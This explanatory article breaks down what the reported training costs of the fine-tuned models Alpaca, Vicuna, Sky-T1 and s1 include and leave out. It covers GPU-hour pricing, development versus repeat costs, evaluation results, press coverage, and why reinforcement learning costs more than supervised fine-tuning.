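# What the reported training costs of Alpaca, Vicuna, Sky-T1 and s1 include and leave out

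## What a training-cost figure can count

Between 2023 and 2025, four university teams took language models that anyone could download, trained them a little further and reported the cost as under $600 for Alpaca, about $300 for Vicuna, under $450 for Sky-T1 and about $20 for s1. A team may count only the computers it rented for one successful training run. It may also include earlier failed runs, the data, its own working hours, or the far larger sum that a company spent on the original model. Each of these is a training cost in ordinary English, and they can differ by a factor of thousands.

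### Base models, fine-tuning and teachers

A language model is a function that takes text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, and training means finding good values for them. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, breaks machine learning into five steps: deciding what goes in and what should come out, getting a dataset, adjusting the weights to make a measure of error as small as possible, testing the result, and using it. Hanada remarks that the dataset could be the hardest part. A price for "training" often covers only the third step, adjusting the weights.

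A company makes a base model by running this procedure on an enormous amount of text, with the next token as the answer to predict. Meta's LLaMA, the base model for both Alpaca and Vicuna, was trained on about a trillion tokens, according to *Vicuna* (2023), the announcement by Vicuna's makers, LMSYS. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* calls the result a "sentence completion engine". It continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Willison considered this lack of training in following instructions the LLaMA models' biggest weakness.

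Fine-tuning can supply what is missing. It repeats the same training procedure, but starts from the finished weights and uses a comparatively small dataset, which for Alpaca was 52,000 examples. The model it starts from counts as the base model even if it already follows instructions. Sky-T1 and s1 both started from such a model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

Writing 52,000 examples by hand is a lot of work. It is cheaper to use the outputs of a stronger model, called a teacher model, as the examples. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers that people had written. They showed these as samples to text-davinci-003, a model that OpenAI sold access to, and had it produce more instructions in the same style, along with the answers. LLaMA then learned to predict the teacher's answers, token by token.

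The cost of using a teacher model includes the answers that are later discarded. NovaSky's *Sky-T1* checked the teacher's mathematics against known solutions and ran its code against tests, then threw out the wrong answers. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions and had a Google model write out its reasoning on them, but trained on only 1,000, chosen for quality, difficulty and variety.

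### From GPU-hours to dollars

The arithmetic of training runs on graphics processors, or GPUs, and the usual unit of account is the GPU-hour, one GPU used for one hour. *Tracing the Evolution of Oracle Bone Characters*, a 2026 paper on ancient Chinese writing, has the bookkeeping in its simplest form. In *Tracing the Evolution of Oracle Bone Characters Across Three Millennia* (2026) one run occupied two H100s, a model of GPU from Nvidia, for about 18 hours, which makes 36 GPU-hours. Five such runs make 180. For a whole project the total is

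$$C_{\text{total}} = \sum_{r} g_r h_r$$

where $g_r$ is the number of GPUs that job $r$ held and $h_r$ the hours it held them. There is nothing to dispute in the multiplication. What can change the answer enormously is the list of jobs under the summation sign, and the paper accordingly puts searches for good settings, exploratory jobs and failed jobs under budget headings of their own.

Multiplying the GPU-hours by a rental price gives a cost in dollars. Using the purchase price would give a figure far too high for a short job. The s1 run used 16 H100s for about half an hour, which would cost less than $50 to rent. Buying them would cost $400,000, based on TechSpot's figure of around $25,000 per H100. Companies use rental prices even for hardware they do not rent. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that mostly runs its own data centres, priced the training of its V3 model at $5.6 million by multiplying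 just under 2.8 million GPU-hours by a hypothetical rental price of $2 per hour, as heise online's *DeepSeek* explains.

Cloud companies rent out the same GPU either on demand or as a spot instance. With on-demand rental, the customer pays a fixed hourly price and decides when to stop. Spot rental is cheaper because the customer uses spare capacity that the provider can take back. Amazon gives two minutes' warning, according to AWS's *Spot Instances*. *SkyNomad* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) puts spot prices at a third to a tenth of on-demand prices.

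Interruptions reduce the savings from spot machines. A training job has to save its state at intervals (a checkpoint), wait for new machines when it loses the old ones, and load everything again. Li and colleagues give five to ten minutes as the time to start fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, and the job repeats that delay at every restart. They also found that a job needing 16 machines at once on Google's cloud would last a median of under an hour before an interruption in one region and over 20 hours in another. In a bad case, with ten minutes of loading in every paid hour, each hour of actual training would cost a fifth more than the quoted price. A two-thirds discount would still only shrink to 60 per cent, before counting any work lost since the last checkpoint. LMSYS used software that managed restarts automatically, and reported that spot rental cut the cost of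 training the larger Vicuna model from around $1,000 to $300.

So two legitimate prices for the same computation can differ by more than a factor of three. Even on the same terms, a GPU-hour has no single price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put an index of completed H100 rentals at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026 and the median advertised on-demand rate at $3.53. The two measures draw on different data, so the gap is not exactly a discount, but 100 GPU-hours would cost $274 at one rate and $353 at the other. Differences of that size affect a training-cost figure much less than the choice of which jobs to count.

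### Three costs and a formula

Repeat cost is what a second party pays to follow a published recipe with the released data and code. Development cost is everything the first team spent, including its time but excluding the cost of creating the base model. From-scratch cost includes both development and the creation of the base model.

A headline cost, the dollar figure that a team or the press attaches to a model, is usually the rental price of the final run, the single training run that produced the released model. DeepSeek stated in its paper, in a passage quoted in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, that its $5.6 million figure covers only the official training of V3. The figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, which are runs that change or remove one ingredient to find out what it contributes. Many readers still took it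 for the total cost. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* compared this to picking one part from a product's bill of materials and calling it the entire cost. That is a fair criticism of the headlines, but DeepSeek's figure is a sound price for a final run.

One formula covers repeat cost and development cost, with different numbers in it:

> (final-run cost × number of run-equivalents) + (examples kept ÷ share surviving filtering × tokens per example × token price) + (hours worked × hourly wage) + evaluation

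From-scratch cost is the development figure with the base model added on.

Final-run cost is the run's GPU-hours times the rental price per GPU-hour. The number of run-equivalents is a project's total training computation divided by the computation in its final run. A project with no other runs has a value of 1, which two abandoned half-length attempts would raise to 2. For very large models, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) uses a range of 1.2 to 4. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports a project in which development runs took 6.85 million of 8.34 million GPU-hours, so the project used between five and six run-equivalents in total. In its post-training stages, which come after the base model is finished, development took more than 91 per cent of the hours, so those stages used more than eleven run-equivalents.

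Fine-tuning is a post-training stage, so the higher number is probably more relevant, though a few students with a small budget may not experiment as freely as a project with millions of GPU-hours. Cheap models can generally be expected to have high multipliers, because a team whose final run costs $100 can easily afford ten more tries. In pretraining, which produces the base model, development had the lowest share because the final runs were so large compared with the experiments.

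The second bracket is the cost of using the teacher model. Dividing the number of examples kept by the share that survives filtering gives the number the team had to request. For s1 the share was about 1.7 per cent, so the team collected about 59 examples for each one it kept. Tokens per example should include both the teacher's input and its output. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), on errors by models that complete computer code, describes about 2.5 million requests, each with roughly 4,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, for totals of about 10 billion and 250 million. Providers commonly charge less for input than for output, so the token price in the formula has to be an average over the two.

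Staff cost is hours worked times hourly wage, but it is hard for outsiders to estimate. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimated research staff costs for only four models, partly because the method needed a list of each model's contributors. The total should also include students' evening work, even though no one is invoiced for it.

Evaluation means testing the models, including those the team then abandons. It is a separate term because it can use about as much compute as training. The code-completion project used about 1,100 H100-hours in total, about 640 on training and 500 on evaluation, including failed jobs and discarded preliminary runs. A typical fine-tuning run there took about an hour on eight GPUs, so a figure for one run would cover only about eight of the 1,100 GPU-hours.

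### One invented project

Suppose two graduate students fine-tune a free base model to answer questions about building regulations. Their final run uses eight GPUs for five hours at $3 per GPU-hour, which costs $120. Development runs use five times as much computation and cost another $600, bringing the total for computation to $720. The students request 20,000 examples from a teacher model and train on the 5,000 that are good enough. At 2,000 tokens per example and $5 per million tokens, the 20,000 examples cost $200. The students work a combined 300 hours, worth $12,000 at $40 an hour. Evaluation costs $180. The company that made the base model spent $1 million on it.

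Suppose a team publishes a model's weights, data and code and announces that it trained the model for $120. Someone else then follows the recipe, using one training run, three hours of work and $10 of checking.

| Item | Repeat cost | Development cost | From-scratch cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training runs | $120 | $720 | $720 |
| Teacher's examples | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| Staff time | $120 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
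| Evaluation | $10 | $180 | $180 |
| Base model | $0 | not counted | $1,000,000 |
| **Total** | **$250** | **$13,100** | **$1,013,100** |

All three totals and the students' $120 are correct for the same model. The students' time is the largest entry in the development column and the most debatable. Counting it as free reduces the total from $13,100 to $1,100. The stranger could cut the cost of the $120 run to about $40 by using spot machines at a third of the price.

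### Sunk cost

The $1 million in the last column and the $0 in the first refer to the same base model. The $1 million is a sunk cost, meaning that the company has already spent it and cannot recover it. It stays the same however many people download the weights, and each additional download adds almost nothing to anyone's costs. An item can therefore be by far the largest part of what a model cost to create and still cost the next user nothing.

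The students' failed runs are similar. The students spent $600 on development runs and mainly learned which settings work. The stranger gets that knowledge by copying a configuration file.

But a sunk cost spares later teams the expense only if the first team shares what the money bought. LMSYS released Vicuna's code and weights but said it had no plan to release the roughly 70,000 conversations it had trained on, so anyone who wanted to repeat the training had to find their own conversations. Licences can also limit what others may reuse. Taori and colleagues published Alpaca's data and recipe but prohibited commercial use, partly because LLaMA's licence did and partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using text-davinci-003's output to develop competing models. To sell a similar chatbot within those terms, a company would have needed another base model and another source of examples.

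## What the Alpaca and Vicuna teams reported in 2023

Stanford researchers announced Alpaca on 13 March 2023, less than three weeks after Meta launched LLaMA, and the Vicuna team followed on 30 March. Stanford adjunct professor Douwe Kiela said in The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), "As soon as the LLaMA model came out, the race was on." Each team announced its results in a blog post with only a few sentences on cost.

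### Alpaca: under $600, teacher included

Taori and colleagues reported paying OpenAI less than $500 to generate the 52,000 examples. They fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model, which has seven billion parameters (7B), for three hours on eight A100s, the Nvidia GPU that preceded the H100. They said this would cost less than $100 with most cloud companies. That works out to less than $4.17 for each of the run's 24 GPU-hours. Since both amounts are upper limits, the true total may have been well under $600.

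Most of Alpaca's reported $600 was spent on using the teacher model. The figure leaves out development runs. The three hours of training were for what the team called its "initial run", and it gave no price for any later run. The team had also asked Meta about releasing fine-tuned versions of the larger LLaMA models, so it had presumably trained some of those or was about to. The $600 also excludes pay for the five doctoral students and three faculty members, who finished in under two months, according to The Stanford Daily.

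The team described Alpaca as cheap to "reproduce". For that, $600 was if anything too high, because anyone with access to LLaMA could download the 52,000 examples and the code and pay only for the 24 GPU-hours.

### Vicuna: $300 for training alone

LMSYS, a group drawn from five universities, put the cost of training its larger model, Vicuna-13B, at around $300. That amount includes nothing for the training examples, which the team would otherwise have had to buy from OpenAI, because they were conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a website called ShareGPT. The $300 also leaves out any development runs, cleaning the conversations, the fees for testing the model and the servers for the public demo.

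Training Vicuna-13B took one day on eight A100s. If that means 24 hours, the run used 192 GPU-hours, and the $300 cost works out to $1.56 per GPU-hour. The on-demand cost of about $1,000 works out to about $5.21 per GPU-hour.

The lower price is plausible for spot machines. SkyPilot, the software LMSYS used to manage them, prints current prices when it starts a job. A later log in SkyPilot's *Llama-3* shows eight A100s on Google's cloud at $14.79 an hour, or $1.85 per GPU-hour. At that price, $300 buys about 20 hours, which is close to a day. In the summer of 2023, when Vicuna's creators adapted their recipe to Llama 2, SkyPilot's *Train Your Own Vicuna on Llama-2* warned that only Google's cloud supported that eight-GPU machine at spot prices, so customers of Amazon or Microsoft would have paid the on-demand rate.

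### Why Vicuna was not half the price of Alpaca

LMSYS printed a table with "$500 (data) + $100 (training)" for Alpaca and "$300 (training)" for Vicuna-13B. The labels are accurate, but without them the totals would suggest that Vicuna cost half as much as Alpaca despite having nearly twice as many parameters. Vicuna's final run used about eight times as many GPU-hours as Alpaca's, 192 against 24. LMSYS explained that its dataset was 40 times larger, because conversations can have many turns, and that it trained on passages up to four times as long.

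| | Alpaca 7B | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Final run, on demand | under $100 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Final run, spot machines | not given | $140 | $300 |
| Paid for teacher's examples | under $500 | $0 | $0 |
| Published figure | under $600 | $140 | $300 |

The first row is the fair comparison, assuming Stanford had on-demand prices in mind. By that comparison, Vicuna cost at least five times as much to train as Alpaca at the same size, and at least ten times as much at 13B. The published figures make Alpaca look more expensive because Stanford paid for its training examples and the Vicuna team rented spot machines.

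### How good the models were

The two projects became famous as much for their teams' claims that the models nearly matched OpenAI's as for their low reported costs, because a low cost means little if the model is bad.

The five student authors tested Alpaca against its teacher, text-davinci-003, by picking the better of two answers to everyday requests, such as writing an email, without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times. With only 179 comparisons, the margin of error on Alpaca's win rate is about seven percentage points either way. Taori and colleagues were surprised by the result and acknowledged that the test might be limited in scale and diversity. They also reported that Alpaca seemed to make things up more often than its teacher, and gave an example in which it named the wrong city as the capital of Tanzania.

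Two months later, largely the same team reported a bigger comparison in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023). Crowdworkers paid to judge answers to 805 instructions preferred Alpaca to text-davinci-003 only 40.7 per cent of the time. They preferred LLaMA without fine-tuning 6.5 per cent of the time, and a model trained on 10,000 of the Alpaca examples 44.3 per cent of the time. The researchers doubted that the model trained on fewer examples was really better, but they saw little or no gain from the other 42,000 examples, so roughly $400 of the original $500 may have been unnecessary.

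Judging one model this way cost $242, more than twice the upper limit on the cost of Alpaca's training run. Alpaca's first evaluation was free only because the Alpaca team did the judging.

LMSYS used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to help write 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, and to score each answer in a pair out of ten. Vicuna's scores totalled 638 and ChatGPT's 693, a ratio of 92 per cent, which LMSYS presented as "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in the announcement's title.

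The figure of 90 per cent of quality is hard to interpret on this scale. GPT-4 gave even plain LLaMA-13B 513 marks, an average of 6.4 out of ten, when comparing it with Vicuna. Vicuna's total was 638 when compared with ChatGPT and 704 when compared with Alpaca, presumably for the same answers. GPT-4 also rated Vicuna's answer at least as good as ChatGPT's on 45 per cent of the questions, which is easier to interpret.

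LMSYS called its evaluation of Vicuna "fun and non-scientific" in a note to the asterisk in the post's title, and repeated in the post that the method was not yet rigorous. It also warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and code, that Vicuna was weak at both, and that the team had not done enough to make the model safe.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, from the same team, then studied AI judges more carefully in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. They also examined several biases in AI judges, including a preference for longer answers. This preference could have favoured Vicuna, because LMSYS had advertised its answers as more detailed than Alpaca's.

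Human judges can be misled too. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of several sizes on ChatGPT's answers, including about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations. Crowdworkers rated about 70 per cent of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On standard tests of knowledge, factual recall and programming, however, the models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge, and a crowdworker who does not know the subject can easily miss the difference. Using a larger base model helped much more than adding examples. But a model trained on 6,000 synthetic examples of one type of factual question came close to ChatGPT on questions of that type.

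Later scores for Alpaca and Vicuna fit this pattern. *GPT4All* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023) reports average scores on seven reasoning tests. Vicuna-13B scored 63.1 and its base model 63.0, while Alpaca scored 62.5 and its base model 61.0. Text-davinci-003 scored 75.7. These tests don't measure how well a model follows instructions in conversation, which is the main ability the fine-tuning had added. So the few hundred dollars spent on fine-tuning usefully changed how LLaMA responded, but closed very little of the gap between it and OpenAI's models.

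### The $600 ChatGPT

The press soon described Alpaca as a copy of ChatGPT. New Atlas reported in the headline of *The genie escapes* that Stanford had copied "the ChatGPT AI" for less than $600. The article gave the split between data and training costs and quoted the team's caveat about its evaluation, but it was wrong about which model Alpaca had matched. Alpaca had matched text-davinci-003, and ChatGPT was considerably better than that model. Dubois and colleagues reported that an AI judge preferred ChatGPT to text-davinci-003 in 89 per cent of comparisons when ChatGPT was free to write at length.

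New Atlas also said that the main cost of OpenAI's models was the training that comes after the base model. If that were true, a $600 substitute for this stage would replace most of what OpenAI had spent. A reader objected in the comments that Meta had used 2,048 A100s for about five months to train LLaMA. A photo caption in the article said that readers could build their own model for under $100, which is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the work, since the training examples were now free.

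Within a week, other outlets had turned the $600 figure, which excluded staff time, into a figure for staff time. Futurism wrote that the clone "costs only $600 to build" and explained the training part of the bill by the time "the researcher spent training Alpaca". Hot Air's *Oops. Stanford basically just stole ChatGPT and cloned it for 600 bucks* (2023), which relied on Futurism, attributed the cost to the hours that researchers had put in and told readers that Stanford had essentially downloaded ChatGPT and renamed it. On the same day, Sjouwerman (2023) invited readers to imagine an "Evil Genie AI for almost nothing" in *The AI Genie Has Escaped*, a post for the security company KnowBe4. Taori and colleagues had acknowledged that publishing their recipe could help bad actors, but they had not estimated what misuse would cost.

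Some readers were more careful. In The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a company selling access to its model lets competitors nearly clone it without the work of building their own fine-tuning data. Alpaca's $500 bought something close to this, although "nearly clone" is too strong given the later tests. Willison shortened Alpaca's cost to "$100 of training compute", which leaves out the teacher model, but he also priced the base model separately, at around $82,000. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's faculty authors, told The Stanford Daily that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA and that the base model was "still a key bottleneck".

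Some of the exaggeration came from one of the five universities behind Vicuna, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). MBZUAI's *Collaboration releases Vicuna* (2023) compared Vicuna's $300 with the "over four million dollars" that it gave as the cost of training ChatGPT. The $300 is the price of one fine-tuning run, while the ChatGPT figure is for training a model from scratch. LMSYS's table had listed 135,000 GPU-hours for Vicuna's base model, about 700 times what the fine-tuning took. MBZUAI also repeated the 90 per cent score without the asterisk, and called it a "subjective" assessment without mentioning that GPT-4 had been the judge.

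### The Google memo

In April 2023, a senior Google engineer who had seen the figures circulated a memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage over competitors. Fortune (2023) identified the engineer as Luke Sernau. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked memo on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it.

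Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. A timeline at the end of the memo listed Vicuna's training cost as $300. Sernau called Vicuna's evaluation method "suspect" but considered the best open models largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT.

Sernau reasonably left out the cost of LLaMA, which was a sunk cost for Google's new rivals because someone had leaked the weights. But Sernau was wrong to treat cheap fine-tuning as a replacement for better base models. Sernau expected small improvements to add up until they outweighed the advantage of size, and called retraining from scratch "the hard path".

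Koala, a chatbot from Berkeley with a listed training cost of $100, was one of the memo's main pieces of evidence. In more than half of comparisons, users had liked it at least as much as ChatGPT. In the month the memo leaked, Gudibande and Wallace, who had helped make Koala, reported with their colleagues that such ratings did not reveal a large gap in ability, and that better base models were the way to close it.

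### GPT4All, a project that counted more

The company Nomic AI built its chatbot GPT4All in the same weeks, also from LLaMA, and published a much fuller account of the costs. In their first report, from March 2023, Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues stated that their models had taken about four days' work, $800 in GPU rental "including several failed trains", and $500 in payments to OpenAI. They reported that training the released model alone took about eight hours on eight A100s and cost $100.

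The stated spending adds up to $1,300, which is 13 times the $100 cost of the final run. Of that, $800 went to GPUs, enough for about eight such runs if the hourly price stayed about the same. Some of that GPU time produced other models, because the team trained several. The other $500 paid for about a million answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT, of which the team kept 437,605. Some of the discarded answers were empty or malformed, and the team dropped one entire source because its answers were too short and too similar.

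Even this account has gaps. "Four days' work" could mean four days for one person or for all five authors. It can hardly cover the whole project, since data collection alone took from 20 to 26 March. The report also doesn't give the cost of this work. In their later paper, Anand and colleagues wrote that research and development costs were "dominated by" the $800 and the $500, which implies that there were other, smaller expenses.

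Still, the $1,300 is much closer to a development cost than any figure the Alpaca or Vicuna teams published. It was in the report, but the GPT4All entry in Sernau's timeline reads "Training Cost: $100".

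## What the Sky-T1 and s1 teams reported in 2025, and later reports

By late 2024 university teams had a new OpenAI model to imitate, o1-preview. It was a reasoning model, meaning it wrote out a long series of intermediate steps, often checking and revising them, before answering. This made it much better at problems such as competition mathematics. OpenAI published neither the model's weights nor its training method. NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, announced Sky-T1 in January 2025 in a post titled "Train your own O1 preview model within $450". The s1 paper, mainly from Stanford and the University of Washington, followed on 31 January.

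### Copying worked solutions

DeepSeek trained R1, its competitor to o1, largely by reinforcement learning. It rewarded the model for reaching correct answers instead of showing it reasoning that people had selected, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). This training takes a lot of computation, but once a reasoning model exists, its worked solutions can serve as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

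Fine-tuning is cheap because the solutions are already written when training starts, so a GPU can process all their tokens at once instead of producing them one by one. It may also need very few examples. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that a base model has already seen a lot of reasoning in the trillions of tokens it was first trained on, so fine-tuning only has to activate an existing ability. Their results fit this idea, since training on s1's 1,000 examples nearly doubled the base model's score on a mathematics competition, even though only 53.6 per cent of the examples reached the right answer by their grader's count.

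### Sky-T1: $450 at list price

NovaSky trained Sky-T1 with three passes over about 17,000 examples. The run took 19 hours on eight H100s, or 152 GPU-hours. The team priced it at about $450, or $2.96 per GPU-hour, using the cloud company Lambda's rates.

Lambda also supported the project with computing, as did another company, Anyscale. The $450 is therefore a list price that the team may not have had to pay, although anyone without a sponsor would. It covers only the final run. The teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba with downloadable weights. NovaSky gave no price for running it, for having an OpenAI model tidy up its answers, or for trials on smaller models.

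### s1: $50, $20 or $6

Muennighoff and colleagues reported that the final training run for s1 took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. That is about 7 GPU-hours, less than a twentieth of the Sky-T1 figure. Dollar figures for the s1 run came later.

The lowest reported cost, $6, began as a guess. On 3 February 2025 Tim Kellogg summarised the paper on Bluesky, gave the length of the run and wrote "so what, ~$6?" Willison repeated the figure to readers as "just $6", without the uncertainty. The run would cost $6 only if an H100 cost 87 cents an hour, less than a third of the rate NovaSky had used.

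The other two figures come from a story on the technology site TechCrunch, which survives as Kowatek's *Researchers created an open rival to OpenAI's o1 'reasoning' model*. The story opened by saying, citing the paper, that the researchers had trained s1 for under $50 in cloud credits. It later reported Niklas Muennighoff's estimate that renting the necessary computers would cost about $20. Mauran's *Researchers created an AI reasoning model on par with OpenAI's o1* reports that Muennighoff told Mashable by email that the cost was an estimate based on the running time and the number of GPUs.

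The $20 figure is about right. In *Inside s1*, sushantvema's notes on a podcast about the model put the rent for 16 H100s at $40 an hour, so 26 minutes would cost about $17. The $50 figure is a safe upper limit, since it would cover H100s at more than $7 an hour per GPU. As with Sky-T1, the team may not have paid either amount, because it did part of the work on a Stanford computing cluster.

All three figures are prices for the same seven GPU-hours, and most headlines used $50. Gizmodo's *New AI Reasoning Model Rivaling OpenAI Trained on Less Than $50* said that nobody could train such a model from scratch for that amount, because s1 drew on Google's earlier training of Gemini, its teacher model. TechCrunch wrote that s1 performed similarly to o1 and R1 in mathematics and coding, but on the competition problems in the paper, s1 scored 56.7 per cent, against 74.4 for o1 and 79.8 for R1. The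 paper's three tests covered mathematics and science but not coding.

### How close they came to o1-preview

Both teams compared their models with o1-preview, which was weaker than the finished o1, on three tests. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from a competition for strong American high-school students, and MATH500 has 500 competition problems of varying difficulty. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, on which experts with doctorates in the relevant subject scored 69.7 per cent. NovaSky also used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

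| Per cent correct | Base model | Fine-tuned model | o1-preview |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Sky-T1, as reported by NovaSky** | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 40.0 |
| MATH500 | 76.2 | 82.4 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 84.6 | 86.3 | 92.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 40.8 | 56.8 | 54.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 9.8 | 17.9 | 16.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 45.5 | 56.8 | 75.2 |
| **s1, as reported by Muennighoff and colleagues** | | | |
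| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 56.7 | 44.6 |
| MATH500 | 84.0 | 93.0 | 85.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 59.6 | 73.3 |

NovaSky described Sky-T1 as on par with o1-preview on popular reasoning and coding tests. That is fair for mathematics and all but the easiest code, but wrong for science. On GPQA Diamond, Sky-T1 scored 56.8 and o1-preview scored 75.2, a gap of about 36 of the 198 questions, which is far too large to be chance. Training on the outputs of QwQ, the teacher model, was unlikely to close that gap, since QwQ scored only 52.5.

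The s1 abstract reports that the model beat o1-preview by "up to 27%" on competition mathematics. This is a relative figure, since s1's AIME score of 56.7 per cent is 27 per cent higher than o1-preview's 44.6 per cent. The difference is 12 percentage points, or between three and four AIME problems.

A test of 30 problems is too small for fine comparisons. Both teams tested the same base model on the same AIME problems, yet one recorded 16.7 per cent and the other 26.7. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, got an average of 13.3. These three measurements of one unchanged model differ by more than s1's lead over o1-preview. The gains from fine-tuning are more reliable, because each team measured its base and fine-tuned models side by side and found an improvement of 27 to 30 points.

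### Budget forcing, a cost that comes later

Part of s1's score came from using more computation on each question. The model produces a special marker when it has finished reasoning. With budget forcing, the software that runs the model can block this marker and insert the word "Wait", so the model keeps reasoning. In one example, s1 counted two r's in "raspberry" and started to end its reasoning. After "Wait", it rechecked the word and found three. The software can also insert the marker early, which forces the model to answer with whatever it has worked out so far.

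Budget forcing adds nothing to the $20 training cost, but users pay for the extra tokens on every question. It raised the AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7 per cent, or two more problems out of 30, and the best result took an average of 7,320 reasoning tokens per problem. The team also compared different words for prompting the model to continue, making it continue twice with each. "Wait" gained one AIME problem, and "Hmm" and "Alternatively" gained none. The improvement levelled off at around six continuations, and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

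The s1 paper's main graph shows accuracy rising steadily as the model reasons for longer, much as OpenAI had shown for o1. In July 2025 Wu examined this result using s1's published answers and four other models. When Wu capped the length of the reasoning, accuracy fell in every model that obeyed the cap, including two that had never been trained on long reasoning. Much of the rise in the s1 graph therefore comes from the software interrupting the model less often.

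Inserting "Wait" did much less. The accuracy of s1 rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth, because the model was switching back and forth between answers to the same problem. Usually the model just repeated itself. Someone who doesn't already know the right answer can't tell when to stop adding the word. DeepSeek's larger-scale imitation of R1, trained on 800,000 examples, averaged 77.8 per cent with no "Wait", one or two.

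Wu contrasts this with models that learn to reason at greater length and become more accurate during reinforcement learning. That contrast makes the s1 team's claim to have reproduced o1's behaviour look weak. But fine-tuning alone had already raised the model's score from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, and Wu's results give no reason to doubt that gain.

### Why reinforcement learning usually costs more

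In reinforcement learning there is no finished solution to read. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek's version, called group relative policy optimisation, gives attempt $i$ a score of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the attempts at that problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every attempt equals the mean and the model has nothing to learn from, though producing the eight attempts used just as much GPU time.

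Training requires fresh attempts throughout, because the model's weights keep changing, and the model generates them one token at a time. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which adapted two models to reason in Cantonese, documents this process in unusual detail. Generating the attempts took 81 per cent of the time in a typical step for the smaller model and 87 per cent for the larger one. The larger model's attempts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the limit of 16,384 and held up the rest.

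Several reports from 2026 list GPU-hours for both kinds of training. *R2-Write* (2026) trained a model to revise its own writing. *DRT* (2026) trained one to reason more briefly about images and text. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) compared the two kinds as alternative ways to train agents for websites and simulated household tasks.

| GPU-hours | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
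|---|---:|---:|
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | 327, with two other stages | 1,697 |
| *R2-Write* | 40 | 580 |
| *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* | 42 | 92 |
| *DRT* | 1,600 (H100) | 1,920 (A100) |

Reinforcement learning took more hours than the supervised stage in all four projects, from 1.2 to 14.5 times as many. For *DRT*, however, it cost less. The supervised stage cost about $8,300 on H100s at $5.19 an hour, while reinforcement learning cost about $4,250 on older A100s at $2.21 an hour.

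Much of the high cost may come from the training method, reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that the two preferred a different next token at only about 1 to 4 per cent of positions. The trained model's choice was almost always among the original model's top five. When the researchers changed only those tokens as the original model was writing, it scored exactly as well as the trained one. Random changes didn't help.

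These positions were mostly places where the original model was unsure how to continue. Akgül and colleagues therefore had base models write a few hundred attempts, kept the problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and trained the model only at the uncertain positions. This matched or beat full reinforcement learning on six mathematics tests, with minutes of training on one GPU and roughly a thousandth of the training cost. The result is good evidence that the base model largely had the ability already, as Muennighoff and colleagues had supposed. The evidence comes from mathematics, though, where a program can check the answer.

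### What later cost figures count

Even ordinary reinforcement learning can require little computing power when the task is narrow. *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a script that needs only two GPUs to train a three-billion-parameter model to solve Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target.

Training for general mathematics takes more compute. Luo, Tan and colleagues at Berkeley trained DeepScaleR with 3,800 A100-hours of reinforcement learning, which they priced at $4,500. They used more than 500 times as many GPU-hours as s1. Their GPUs were slower, but their model had about a twentieth as many parameters. DeepScaleR scored 43.1 per cent on AIME 2024, almost the same as Sky-T1.

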